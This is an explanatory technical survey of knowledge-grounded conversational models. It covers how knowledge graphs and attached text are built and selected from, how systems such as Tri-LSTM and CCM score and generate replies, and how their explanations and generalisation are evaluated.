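# Conversational models that draw on knowledge graphs and text: how they are built, and how to test their explanations and their generalisation

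## What a knowledge-grounded conversational model is

A knowledge-grounded conversational model is a program that chats with a person and draws on an external store of information when it replies. The store may be a knowledge graph, a collection of text such as encyclopedia articles or customer reviews, or a combination of the two. The task resembles question answering but is looser, because the program has to find facts that suit the conversation, and some replies need none. *Flexible End-to-End Dialogue System for Knowledge Grounded Conversation* (2017) gives the example of two friends talking about a singer named Jay. If one asks for a recommendation, the other has to know some of Jay's songs and may name one or several. If the other merely hopes that Jay will sing more, the reply requires no knowledge.

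### Graphs, triples and replies

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network whose vertices are things or ideas and whose edges are labelled relations between them. A single fact, written as first item, relation, second item, is called a triple. *Augmenting End-to-End Dialogue Systems with Commonsense Knowledge* (Young, Cambria and colleagues, 2017) uses the triple (insomnia, IsA, sleep problem) from ConceptNet, a graph of commonsense knowledge. A factual graph such as Freebase instead holds facts about named people, works and places. *Improving LLM's Attachment to External Knowledge In Dialogue Generation Tasks* (Sheikhi, Huang and Zaïane, 2025) gives a factual example, (GOT, written_by, George R.R. Martin).

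Triples link into paths because the second item of one triple can be the first item of another, and these paths matter in conversation. *DyKgChat* (Tuan, Chen and Lee, 2019) matched the scripts of two television series to graphs of their characters. The things that characters named in their replies were mostly two or three edges away from anything in the preceding line or the scene. For example, a friend's home is two edges away from a person, since one edge links the person to the friend and another links the friend to the home.

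Some systems choose a reply from a list of candidates. They compute a score f(x, y) for how well each candidate y fits the message x, and return the candidate with the highest score. Other systems write the reply one word at a time, basing each word on the message and the words already written. Young and colleagues chose replies from a list because this method is easier to evaluate and needs much less training data. Writing replies is more natural, since it doesn't require a list, but the systems of the time tended to produce dull or vague replies.

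### Why dialogue alone was not enough

*A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) shows how dull a neural model's replies can be. Li and colleagues trained a neural network on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles, then asked it what it was doing, what its name was and how old it was. Its top-ranked reply to all three questions was "I don't know". Sensible answers, such as "My name is Robert" and "Twenty-five", ranked lower. Li and colleagues attributed this to the training objective, which rewards the most probable reply to a message. Stock phrases are fairly probable after almost any message, so they rank above specific replies, each of which is rare.

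To fix this, they kept the same data but changed how replies were scored. Instead of log p(T|S), the log-probability of reply T given message S, they used log p(T|S) − λ log p(T). The second term penalises replies that are probable whatever the message, and the weight λ sets how heavily. Replies became more varied, but rescoring cannot supply facts that are missing from the training conversations.

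Ghazvininejad, Brockett and colleagues (2017) tried to supply that missing content in *A Knowledge-Grounded Neural Conversation Model*. In their example, a user writes that they are going to Kusakabe, a restaurant, tonight. A model trained only on dialogue wishes them a great time, whereas a person tells them what to order. Conversation datasets had grown enormously but were still far from covering every entry in Wikipedia or every restaurant on the review site Foursquare, so a model could only deflect when a user mentioned one it had no information about. Ghazvininejad and colleagues therefore used 23 million Twitter conversations to teach their model how people talk and 1.1 million Foursquare tips to supply content. Crowdworkers who compared it with a model that had no tips judged it slightly more informative, by 0.521 to 0.479 on a scale where the two scores sum to 1, and saw no significant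 difference in appropriateness.

### Why join a graph to text

By 2019 some researchers had tied replies to triples and others had tied them to passages of text. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2019) argued in *Knowledge Aware Conversation Generation with Explainable Reasoning over Augmented Graphs* that each approach had what the other lacked. Edges in a graph narrow the choice of knowledge. If the user mentions a film, the candidates are the vertices connected to that film, and the edge labels indicate what sort of knowledge each one holds. But a vertex in an ordinary graph holds only a single word or name, which provides little content for a reply. A sentence from a review provides more, but if the sentences are in an unstructured list, the model has to find the right one by matching language alone.

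AKGCM attaches sentences to a factual graph as extra vertices, so a path through the graph can end at a whole sentence. In one example, about the film *Monsters University*, the user remarks that comic scenes make them want to watch a film again. The system selects a viewer's comment that the film was worth watching a second and possibly a third time, which is relevant to the remark where a triple naming the director would not be.

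The argument holds only if the right sentence is within a few edges of something the user said. If the conversation depends on a connection missing from the graph, narrowing removes the right sentence along with the wrong ones. Even when two things are connected in the graph, one may not be a natural topic to follow the other. In *OpenDialKG*, Moon, Shah and colleagues (2019) start from *The Catcher in the Rye* and find edges to Nathaniel Hawthorne and to the number 277. Both links are factually correct, but only Hawthorne is a natural next topic.

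### From message to reply

*Difference-aware Knowledge Selection for Knowledge-grounded Conversation Generation* (2020) divides work on these systems into the problems of selecting knowledge and generating a reply that uses it. A smaller step comes before both.

That step links the message to the store. Ghazvininejad and colleagues looked for the exact Twitter handle of a business, a method that rarely makes a wrong link but misses many correct ones. Young and colleagues checked every sequence of up to five words against the entries in ConceptNet. A message matched 2.8 entries on average, and those entries retrieved about 150 triples.

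Very few of the 150 will be relevant to a given reply, so knowledge selection is a separate problem. Liu and colleagues define it as choosing the vertex v that maximises P(v | X, G, start), where X is the message, G is the graph and start is a vertex that resembles X. Some systems score facts one by one, and others follow a path through the graph. Moon and colleagues study only the selection step, predicting which entity the next turn should mention but not composing the sentence.

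The last step produces the reply. If the system writes its own reply, each word depends on the selected knowledge as well as on the message and the words so far, and the system may copy words directly from the knowledge. A system that instead picks its reply from a set of candidates uses the knowledge to score them. Young and colleagues score each candidate by adding its fit with the message to its fit with the retrieved triple that suits it best, so the system selects the knowledge and the reply together.

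When a system retrieves irrelevant text, the mistake can carry into its reply. One user of the system that Ghazvininejad and colleagues built wished that a restaurant would offer a vegetarian option besides its mushroom burger. The system had retrieved an irrelevant tip, and its reply praised a clothes shop as the best J.Crew in the world.

### What "explainable" can mean

Designers claimed two benefits for this arrangement. One was that the system could explain a reply by showing the fact or path behind it. Liu and colleagues had in mind users who want to know how something new in a reply connects to what they said, and business users who cannot act on advice without a justification. Moon and colleagues offered the path to each entity as a natural explanation of the model's choice.

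Whether the claim holds depends on whether an explanation should be plausible or faithful. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, showed that researchers often confuse the two. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because the highlights would reveal whether the answer was right, even though they would not accurately reflect how the model reached it.

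They conclude that human ratings measure only plausibility, because a person who could check the explanation against the model's workings would not need the explanation. They also warn against accepting that a design is "inherently interpretable" without testing the claim.

The warning applies to conversational systems with separate components for selecting facts and writing responses. A path shows how the selector arrived at a fact, but not whether the writer used it, so a path could explain the selection well without explaining the sentence. Jacovi and Goldberg describe one kind of test, erasure, which removes what the explanation names as important and checks whether the output changes. For a graph, that means deleting or altering triples, which is a form of perturbation. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather have researchers measure degrees of faithfulness than give a yes or no. The tests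 remain unsettled, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that they rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

### What "generalises" can mean

The second claimed benefit is that the system copes better with people, films or topics absent from its training data. The reasoning is that the model learns how to use knowledge, while the knowledge stays in a store that anyone can extend. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) recount in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* that for decades researchers tested generalisation by splitting one dataset at random into training and test parts. Models that scored well on such splits could still fail on data that differed in topic, style or source. Researchers working on knowledge-grounded conversation use "generalisation" in four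 senses.

- **Less training data.** Liu and colleagues cut their training set to as little as a tenth, about 3,400 pairs of messages and replies, and watched how far performance fell. Hupkes and colleagues treat a low appetite for data as a correlate of generalisation. It is weak evidence about unfamiliar films, since the test conversations stay the same.
- **New entities.** Ghazvininejad and colleagues reasoned that their model could reply sensibly about a pizzeria that its training conversations never mentioned, because the tips about the pizzeria would arrive at the moment of use.
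- **New topics or domains.** Moon and colleagues trained on conversations about films and tested on conversations about books and music. Here the entities change, and so do the relations worth following.
- **A changed graph.** Tuan and colleagues revise a triple, say by giving a character a new enemy, and require the reply to follow without retraining. They count how often the reply changes at all, and separately how often it changes to an entity that the new graph supports, because a model can also change its reply for the worse.

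A model that succeeds in one sense may still fail in the others. For example, it might use tips about a new restaurant to respond well, but repeat a fact about an old one that is now out of date.

### The measures

Researchers mostly score selection with recall@k, which is how often the correct item is among the model's first k choices. Recall@1 is also called Hit@1. A score means little without the size of the candidate pool. Young and colleagues gave their model 10 candidate replies, so random guessing would score 10% at k = 1 and 50% at k = 5. Adding ConceptNet triples raised recall@1 from 73.6% to 77.5%, compared with 87.0% for people. Moon and colleagues' model reached 13.2% at k = 1, with an initial pool of more than 100,000 entities.

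The usual measures for written replies are BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and word sequences that a reply shares with a reference reply written by a person. BLEU measures how much of the system's reply occurs in the reference, and BLEU-4 uses sequences of up to four words. ROUGE measures how much of the reference occurs in the system's reply. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order.

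Both measures can give a low score to a good reply because it differs from the reference, and conversation allows many good replies. Ghazvininejad and colleagues acknowledged evidence that BLEU correlates poorly with human judgement for single sentences, and computed it over whole test sets instead. Their best system scored 1.08 out of 100. AKGCM scored 30.84 on a dataset of film conversations. People had written the reference replies in that dataset by copying or adapting sentences from the same background text that the system searched, which probably explains much of the gap. Because of the measures' limitations, most studies also ask people to judge whether replies are appropriate and informative.

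### What large language models changed

Conversational models were originally given outside knowledge because they had no other way to get it. Large language models already hold much of it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3, both since superseded, could reproduce 95–98% of them when given the passage that led up to the fact. Without step-by-step reasoning, the same models still failed to recall 25–33% of the facts when asked about them in varied ways, and they did worst on obscure facts. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, had three families of models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. In a random sample of the claims, 68.4% were true, and 30.5% could not be confirmed or refuted using Wikipedia or a selection of websites. An outside store of knowledge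 that people can check and correct is therefore still useful for little-known people and places.

Supplying facts has also become easier, because a designer can put triples in the prompt. Sheikhi and colleagues did this with Qwen-7B, a fairly small language model they had not trained for the task. It scored 85.2 out of 100 for how well the entity in its reply matched the one in the supplied triple, while DialogGSR, an earlier specialised system, scored 55.6. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, liken this kind of lookup to an open-book exam. They also describe recent systems that retrieve from a graph and from plain text together, so the older argument for combining the two still holds. Building a graph can still be slow, and in one system they cite, GPT-4 took 281 minutes to build one from a million tokens (words or parts of words) of text.

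Sheikhi and colleagues also found that language models drifted to what they had learned in training, even with exactly the right triples in the prompt. They call this fault detachment, and the older systems could hardly have had it. It complicates both claimed benefits. A triple in the prompt explains a reply only if the model used it rather than producing the same fact from its training. And a film missing from the training conversations may have appeared thousands of times in the text the language model learned from.

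## Choosing a knowledge graph and attaching text to it

Designers have to decide what a graph will contain before a system can select from it. A graph of everyday knowledge can help with a remark about insomnia but not with a question about who directed a film. The source of the graph also affects how accurate its facts are and how quickly they go out of date.

### Commonsense graphs

ConceptNet is one of the most popular graphs of everyday knowledge. It grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, an MIT project that asked web volunteers for statements such as "a coat is used for keeping warm". Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016), in *ConceptNet 5.5*, describe its later sources as a mixture of expert-made resources, crowdsourcing and games designed to collect facts. *Generalizable Neuro-symbolic Systems for Commonsense Question Answering* (2022) gives its size as over 21 million edges and 8 million vertices.

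Those totals cover many languages, and much of the English part resembles dictionary entries more than common sense. Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020), in *COMET-ATOMIC 2020*, counted 3.4 million English triples in version 5.7. About 90% of them record what kind of thing something is or how words relate to each other, for instance as synonyms. Most of the rest describes physical objects, including what they are made of and where people find them. ConceptNet therefore suits small talk about food, travel or pets, but contains little that would help a model respond to someone describing a quarrel with their sister.

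ATOMIC was built for that second kind of conversation. Its 880,000 triples describe events and the people in them: what a person intended, what they needed beforehand, how they feel afterwards and what they will want next. One triple gives "to maintain the car" as the intention behind getting a car repaired. Crowdworkers wrote and checked all the triples. Hwang and colleagues found only 0.1% of ATOMIC's triples in the commonsense part of ConceptNet, and only 0.3% of that part's triples in ATOMIC.

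*CRISP* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a later graph from the ATOMIC family to generate practice conversations in which a therapist helps someone question a negative thought. Before each stage of a conversation, the researchers summarised the person's situation, treated the summary as the first item of a triple, and inferred what the person might intend, want, feel or need. A graph of facts about what objects are made of would have been little use for these inferences.

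ATOMIC is harder to search because its vertices are whole phrases, such as "PersonX gets X's car repaired", and a user will seldom type the exact words. Hwang and colleagues addressed this by training language models on the triples to generate the second item from a new first item and a relation. Given "take a nap" and the relation Causes, such a model might write "have energy". Raters accepted 84.5% of the best model's completions, all for first items absent from its training triples. However, nobody has checked the new triple when a system generates it, so a system that shows it to a user as the fact behind a reply is using one model's unchecked output to support another's.

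Checked triples can be wrong too. Young and colleagues cite *Representing General Relational Knowledge in ConceptNet 5* (Speer and Havasi, 2012), in which people judged 15.5% of ConceptNet's assertions false or vague. At that rate, about 23 of the roughly 150 triples that Young and colleagues retrieved for each message would be false or vague.

Hwang and colleagues later drew 3,000 random triples from ConceptNet's commonsense subset and had three crowdworkers rate each one. A majority rated 7.5% of the triples false, far-fetched or meaningless, and another 3.9% received no clear judgement. ATOMIC did about as well, with 10.0% rejected. The lower figure for ConceptNet doesn't show that the graph improved after 2012, because the second study covered a different version, left out most of the graph, and its raters answered a different question. Both studies suggest that designers should expect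 about one triple in ten to be bad.

### Factual graphs

Freebase and Wikidata suit conversations about films, music, books or sport. Freebase had about 2.4 billion facts on 44 million topics in early 2014, and Wikidata now has more than 123 million entries. Neither contains much about why a film might make someone cry or whether it is worth seeing twice.

Google took Freebase offline in 2016 and helped to move its data to Wikidata, which volunteers and automated programs still edit. Researchers still use Freebase, however. For example, *DAGR* (Six, Dufraisse and de Chalendar, 2025) tests its question-answering system on two sets of questions built from it. A frozen graph is convenient for research because every system is tested against the same facts, but a conversational product needs a source that someone still maintains.

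Wikidata also records more than a triple can hold. An editor can attach a date to a city's population and, when a property has several values, mark the most current one as preferred. A designer who copies only the triples loses this information, and the system can then present a population from 2011 as current.

### Graphs extracted from documents

No ready-made graph covers a company's repair manuals or a hospital's internal guidelines, so a designer who wants such a graph has to build it from the documents. Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs Meet Graph Neural Networks*, divide the work into extraction, which finds the names in a text and the relations between them, and fusion, which links each name to the entity it refers to and merges duplicates. A language model can now do both from a prompt.

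Errors accumulate because a triple is correct only if all of its parts are. Suppose a program identifies each of the two items and the relation correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. Then only about 73% of its triples (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) will be correct.

TransOMCS, an extracted graph in the comparison by Hwang and colleagues, did much worse than this. Its 18.48 million triples were extracted automatically from grammatical analyses of web text, using ConceptNet's set of relations. Raters accepted 41.7% of them, against 88.6% for ConceptNet's commonsense subset. The choice of relations doesn't explain the gap, which was wider when only triples about where things are found were compared (34.3% against 89.4%).

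The size of TransOMCS also did not make up for its errors. Training the language model GPT-2 XL on ConceptNet raised the share of its generated triples that were acceptable from 50.3% to 74.5%. Training it instead on TransOMCS, after removing triples with low confidence scores, lowered the share from 28.7% to 26.9%.

That pipeline relied on a grammatical parser. Current language models take in far more context and should make fewer mistakes, so 41.7% is a poor guide to the quality of a graph extracted today. Errors still matter, though. Six and colleagues warn that a language model supplied with a graph becomes dependent on the graph's noise and gaps. It therefore makes sense to measure the error rate for each new collection. The rating method above would work if raters saw the source sentence beside each triple, since a triple can be true and still not follow from the document.

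### Attaching sentences to a factual graph

Extraction also discards wording. A program might reduce a reviewer's sentence about a film's last scene to (film, has_ending, quiet), which does little to help a system produce an interesting reply. An augmented graph keeps the whole sentence and uses the graph structure only to record what the sentence is about.

Liu and colleagues split the documents related to a factual graph into sentences and match the entities mentioned in each sentence to vertices in the graph. Each sentence becomes a new vertex, joined to the entities it mentions. The original triples stay unchanged.

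Their film graph, built for AKGCM, has 117,373 vertices, 11 relations and 251,138 triples. Of the vertices, 96,345 (82%) hold text from sources such as plot summaries, film trivia and Reddit comments, and the other 21,028 hold ordinary entities and words. Replies in the dataset drew on 27,586 of the text vertices but only 2,620 of the factual ones, so the factual vertices served mainly as a way of reaching the text. Their second graph, built for conversations based on Wikipedia, is denser, with 290,075 vertices and 2,570,227 triples, or about nine triples per vertex compared with two in the film graph.

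In this invented example, Mirela Tannock directed two films, *The Paper Lighthouse* and then *Nine Winters*. The first two triples below come from the factual graph, and the third attaches a sentence from a review.

| First item | Relation | Second item |
|---|---|---|
| *The Paper Lighthouse* | directed_by | Mirela Tannock |
| Mirela Tannock | directed | *Nine Winters* |
| *Nine Winters* | has_review | "Nine Winters ends in near silence, and nobody in my cinema moved." |

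Suppose the review read: "Nine Winters ends in near silence, and nobody in my cinema moved. I went back the next day." The program splits the review into its two sentences. It matches the name "Nine Winters" in the first sentence to the film's vertex, creates a new vertex for the sentence and joins the two with a has_review edge. The graph now has four vertices, and when a user mentions *The Paper Lighthouse*, the program can follow three edges to reach a remark about the director's other film.

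The second sentence names nothing, so the program has nowhere to attach it. This is common in real reviews. The comment that AKGCM selected about *Monsters University* refers only to "this movie". To keep such sentences, a builder has to record which film the document is about and attach every sentence to that film. This works for a review of one film, but will attach some sentences to the wrong film in an article that compares several.

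The direction of the edges also matters. The second triple runs from the director to the film. If the graph held only (*Nine Winters*, directed_by, Mirela Tannock), a program that followed edges in their written direction would reach Tannock and stop. Adding the reverse of every triple avoids this but doubles the number of edges.

### Names linked to the wrong thing

Matching a name in a text to a vertex is called entity linking. It is needed when the builder attaches sentences to the graph and again whenever a user sends a message. Names are often ambiguous. For example, Wikidata has one entry called "Elvis Presley" for the singer and another for his self-titled album, and only the surrounding words show which one a speaker means.

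ConceptNet partly avoids the problem because its vertices are words and phrases, so a program can find them by comparing strings. Young and colleagues used this method for speed and to miss as few concepts as possible. They checked each word both as written and in its stemmed form, and skipped common words such as "the". However, a single vertex can cover several meanings of a word, so a match on "bark" can return facts about both dogs and trees.

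A linking error during a conversation is usually easy to see. If a user writes "we spent nine winters in Norway" and the program links the phrase to Tannock's film, the reply will be about the film. An error made while building the graph is harder to catch. Suppose another director had also made a film called *Nine Winters*, and the builder attached a review of it to Tannock's. The reply would be fluent and on topic, and the path from *The Paper Lighthouse* to its director, to her second film, to the review would look reasonable. Only someone who had seen the film would notice the mistake. It would also recur in every conversation that used that text, whereas a misread message affects only one exchange.

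### Missing edges and stale facts

Sun and colleagues list incompleteness among the main unsolved problems of knowledge graphs. Graphs of everyday knowledge are sparse too. In the version of ConceptNet that Young and colleagues used, more than half of the 1.4 million concepts appeared in only one triple.

A missing edge produces no obvious error. Without the triple (Mirela Tannock, directed, *Nine Winters*), the review is still in the graph, but no path leads to it from *The Paper Lighthouse*. The system gives a vaguer remark or a less suitable fact instead, and someone reading the reply can't tell whether the selector chose badly or couldn't reach the right sentence. A developer can check by counting how often the right sentence is within reach of the starting vertex, using conversations in which people have marked that sentence. The tests on unfamiliar data address how gaps in the graph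 affect answers.

Stale facts are the reverse case, since the system finds the fact it looked for but the fact is out of date. If the film graph also held (Mirela Tannock, latest_film, *Nine Winters*), that triple would become false when her third film came out. The reply would still agree with the graph, so an automatic check of the reply against the graph would pass it. To detect the error, someone has to compare the graph with a newer source, or at least know when each fact was entered.

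Commonsense graphs go out of date more slowly, because facts such as insomnia being a sleep problem rarely change. But they depend on a few maintainers. When leaving the software company Luminoso, Speer (2021) announced on the ConceptNet blog that the project would continue but that this copy of its site would no longer be updated.

### Vertices with too many neighbours

Some vertices have so many edges that reaching them is almost useless. In the ConceptNet data that Young and colleagues used, concepts had 4.3 triples each on average, but each concept matched in a message retrieved more than 50. One reason is that people talk mostly about common things, which have the most edges. The lookup also returned every triple with the concept at either end, so "dog" retrieved facts about dogs and about anything related to dogs.

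Factual graphs have the same problem. In a full-sized version of the film graph, adding (*Nine Winters*, genre, drama) would link the film to a drama vertex that thousands of other films share. If the program followed edges in both directions, those films would be two steps from *Nine Winters*, and their reviews would be three steps away. The program might then base a reply on a fact that is true and connected to the message but irrelevant to it. To look for the cause, a developer can count the candidates retrieved for each message and list the vertices that contribute most of them.

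The usual remedy is to remove edges. When Hwang and colleagues merged part of ConceptNet into a new version of ATOMIC, they dropped synonyms, loose links such as RelatedTo, triples with low confidence weights, and most statements about what kind of thing something is. They kept 172,000 of the 3.4 million English triples, about 5%. Raters accepted at least 93% of the triples they kept without further editing.

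That filter suited its purpose of collecting knowledge that language models of the time lacked, but it would suit some conversational systems badly. Filtering by relation removes noise, but it can also remove a connection needed for a reply. For example, the filter was designed to remove triples such as (Insomnia, IsA, sleep problem), which Young and colleagues used to show how ConceptNet could connect a complaint about insomnia to advice about sleeping.

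### Connected structure or rich text

Even with a clean graph, a designer has to decide how much to rely on the graph's connections and how much on the wording of the text. Suppose a user asks what else the director of *The Paper Lighthouse* has made, and whether it is any good. A search that compares only wording may miss the film graph's review of the director's other film, since the review mentions neither *The Paper Lighthouse* nor a director. If the search does find the review, its text still doesn't show that the two films are related. The triples show that they share a director, but without the review the system can give only the other film's title.

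Liu and colleagues measured what the text contributed to AKGCM by removing the text vertices from its graph. BLEU-4 fell from 30.84 to 0.61, which is close to total failure. But the test was severe, because they removed the text only at the testing stage, from a system trained to use it, and the reference replies were copied or adapted from the same text. A system trained on triples alone might have done better.

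The graph's structure seems to contribute much less. Another system in the same study used a reading-comprehension model instead of the graph to pick a passage from the background text. It found the right knowledge 40.80% of the time, against 42.04% for AKGCM, and its replies scored slightly higher on BLEU-4, at 32.45. With the full training data, the graph therefore improved selection by little more than one percentage point. The better arguments for the graph are that AKGCM held up better when Liu and colleagues cut the training data, and that it leaves a path people can inspect.

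Six and colleagues found a related tension in question answering, where their system retrieves a small piece of a graph for a language model to read. The system breaks a complicated question into simpler ones and scores every vertex and edge by how closely its text resembles both the simple question and the original. An algorithm then picks a connected piece with a high total score, which can include a poorly matching vertex if that vertex joins two good ones. In the film graph, Tannock's vertex would be kept for this reason.

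Giving more weight to the simple questions made the retrieved piece more likely to contain the exact answer. The pieces for the different steps formed a denser, better-connected graph when the original question had more weight, and language models tended to answer better from connected graphs. Intermediate weightings, which balanced close textual matches with well-connected facts, gave the most accurate answers.

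When Six and colleagues raised the limits for each simple question from three vertices and five edges to five vertices and seven edges, the larger models improved only marginally, which they attributed to added noise. They used LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards, and a stronger model may be better at ignoring irrelevant facts. Their questions also had definite answers, whereas in conversation several facts may suit the same message, so it is harder to say which retrieved facts are noise.

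## Scoring retrieved facts against the message and the reply

The simplest way to use a knowledge graph in conversation is to retrieve every triple that touches a word or phrase in the message, then use a trained scoring function to pick out the few that are useful. The program doesn't plan a route through the graph. Two early systems used this method. Tri-LSTM, built by Young and colleagues, uses the triples to choose among ready-made replies, while the later CCM uses them to write its own.

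### Tri-LSTM

Tri-LSTM first matches phrases in the message to concepts in ConceptNet and retrieves a list of assertions (ConceptNet's term for triples). In one example, a user complains of insomnia and overwork and thinks a few days off in Hawaii might help. The message matches five concepts: "suffering", "insomnia", "hawaii", "too much work" and "days off". The retrieved assertions include (insomnia, IsA, sleep problem), (hawaii, UsedFor, tourism) and (too much work, CausesDesire, plan vacation).

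The model then uses LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) to turn the message, each candidate reply and each assertion into a vector of 256 numbers. An LSTM is an older kind of neural network that processes a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. The summary after the last word is the vector. One LSTM processes both messages and replies. Another processes the assertions as strings of words, treating the relation as a word, so it could also process a sentence from a document.

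The score of a reply is

f(x, y) = σ( xᵀWy + max aᵀWₐy ), with the maximum taken over all assertions a in Aₓ.

Here x, y and a are the vectors for the message, the reply and an assertion, and Aₓ is the set of assertions retrieved for the message. W is a 256 × 256 grid of weights, one for each pairing of a number in x with a number in y. The product xᵀWy multiplies each pair by its weight and adds up the results to measure how well the reply fits the message. Similarly, aᵀWₐy measures how well the reply fits an assertion. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), maps the total to a value between 0 and 1, so the score can serve as a probability during training. A higher total always gives a higher output, so the ranking stays the same. The model learned its weights from a million real pairs of messages and replies, labelled 1, and a million pairs with a random reply, labelled 0.

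The table below works through the insomnia message with invented scores.

| | "Yeah, me too!" | "A cup of milk before bed could help you sleep." |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with the message | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Fit with (insomnia, IsA, sleep problem) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Fit with (hawaii, UsedFor, tourism) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Total: message plus best assertion | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| After the sigmoid | 0.57 | 0.73 |

The dull reply scores 0.2 against the message alone, and the useful reply scores 0.1. Adding the best assertion reverses the ranking, because the graph connects insomnia to sleep and the useful reply is about sleep.

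### Why only the best assertion counts

A reply usually relates to at most one or two of the retrieved assertions. Suppose a message retrieves 150 assertions, about the average number, and one scores 0.9 for a certain reply while the other 149 score 0. The mean score is 0.006, so averaging would nearly erase the useful fact, whereas the maximum is still 0.9. Young and colleagues also chose the maximum partly because ConceptNet contains false and vague assertions, which do no harm as long as they don't score highest.

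Taking the maximum separately for each reply also lets different replies draw on different facts. "Enjoy your vacation!" suits the same message as the advice about milk, but draws on the assertion about Hawaii and tourism. If the lookup finds no concepts, the second term is zero and the formula reduces to Dual-LSTM's, the version without knowledge.

The method has two weaknesses. First, a longer list of assertions gives more chances for an accidental match, and one message, asking what colour shoes to wear to a wedding, retrieved 1,570 assertions. Second, aᵀWₐy compares the assertion only with the reply. A user who writes that they can't stand Hawaii will retrieve the same facts about Hawaii as one who longs to go there, and those facts will raise the score of "Enjoy your vacation!" equally for both, so only the message term can count against that reply for the first user.

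### The Twitter test

Young and colleagues tested the model on 10,000 Twitter messages. For each message, it had to pick the real reply from ten candidates. The other nine were random replies from elsewhere.

| | Recall@1 | Recall@2 | Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-LSTM, without knowledge | 73.6% | 85.6% | 95.9% |
| Tri-LSTM, with knowledge | 77.5% | 88.0% | 96.6% |
| People | 87.0% | not given | not given |

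Tri-LSTM picked the right reply for about 390 more messages than Dual-LSTM did, closing a little under a third of the gap between Dual-LSTM and people. The difference is too large to be due to which messages happened to be in the test, although Young and colleagues called the gains not "spectacular".

The test favoured the method because every message in it had to contain at least one ConceptNet concept. In ordinary use some messages contain none, and the assertions can't help with those. If a fifth of messages had no concept, the gain of 3.9 points would shrink to about 3.1. This bias is likely to be small, though, because ConceptNet covers so many everyday words that the rule probably excluded few messages.

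The random candidates are a bigger limitation. Most of them are off topic, so an assertion can help just by supplying a word related to the subject. When someone wrote "bonjour madame", Tri-LSTM used (bonjour, IsA, hello in french) to choose a reply about improving one's French, while Dual-LSTM chose "yeah me too!". The test gives little evidence of whether the assertions would help to choose among ten replies all about French. Tri-LSTM also had an extra LSTM and grid of weights, and some of its gain could come from these rather than from the facts. Later researchers ran tests with corrupted graphs for this reason.

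Dual-LSTM, the version without the graph, already had some of the graph's knowledge. Both versions answered the question about shoes with "very pale pink or black", although only Tri-LSTM had the assertion that pink is related to colour. Dual-LSTM had evidently learned the connection from its training conversations and word vectors.

### CCM: attention while reading and writing

A system that writes its own reply has no finished candidates to compare with the assertions. *Commonsense Knowledge Aware Conversation Generation with Graph Attention* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2018) instead uses attention, a weighted average whose weights the model calculates. The model scores each item and applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, giving positive weights that add up to 1.

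For each word in the message, CCM retrieves a small graph containing the word and its immediate neighbours. A word with no match gets a placeholder. CCM represents the items and relations as vectors from TransE, a method that adjusts the vectors so that the vector for a fact's first item plus the vector for its relation is close to the vector for its second item. A small network then adapts these vectors to conversational text.

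CCM applies attention first when it reads the message. It summarises each word's graph as a vector g:

g = Σ αₙ[hₙ; tₙ], where αₙ is the softmax of βₙ = (Wᵣrₙ)ᵀ tanh(Wₕhₙ + Wₜtₙ).

For the nth triple, hₙ, rₙ and tₙ are the vectors of the first item, the relation and the second item. [hₙ; tₙ] is the two item vectors joined end to end, the Ws are learned weights, and tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. A triple gets a large weight αₙ if its relation scores highly with its two items. CCM joins g to the word's vector before encoding the message, so even a word that was rare in training comes with information about its neighbours in the graph.

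Zhou and colleagues call this static attention, because the weights depend only on the triples. The word "bark" therefore gets the same g in a message about a dog as in one about a tree.

The weights do change while CCM writes. Before each word it has a vector s that summarises its progress through the reply, and it uses s to calculate three things:

- the probability pᵢ of using graph i, which is the softmax of vᵀ tanh(Ws + Ugᵢ)
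- the probability qⱼ of using triple j within that graph, which is the softmax of kⱼᵀMs, where kⱼ is the triple's three vectors joined together
- the probability γ that the next word should come from a graph at all

Here v, W, U and M are again learned weights. The probability of writing the neighbouring entity in triple j of graph i is γ × pᵢ × qⱼ, and the probability of an ordinary word is (1 − γ) times its probability in the general vocabulary. CCM feeds the weighted averages of the graphs and triples back into s, so they influence its choice of ordinary words too.

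One test message was "Why are you so breakable?", and the retrieved triples linked "breakable" to "glass", "brittle" and "rule". Suppose that, partway through the reply, γ is 0.5, the graph for "breakable" has probability 0.8, and the triple containing "brittle" has probability 0.7 within that graph. CCM would then generate "brittle" as the next word with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.28. Its actual reply was "Because I'm a brittle man."

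### How well CCM did

Zhou and colleagues compared CCM with three other systems trained on the same Reddit conversations. Seq2Seq had no graph. MemNet stored triples as vectors in a memory, and CopyNet could copy words from triples but handled each triple separately.

The main automatic measure was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the words a person wrote. A perplexity of 39 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 39 equally likely words, so lower is better. Crowdworkers also compared replies to 400 messages, with seven judges for each pair. The last two columns give the share of comparisons CCM won against each system, excluding ties.

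| System | Perplexity | Graph entities per reply | CCM more appropriate | CCM more informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 47.02 | 0.717 | 61.6% | 66.2% |
| MemNet | 46.85 | 0.761 | 60.2% | 64.7% |
| CopyNet | 40.27 | 0.96 | 60.0% | 64.0% |
| CCM | 39.18 | 1.180 | | |

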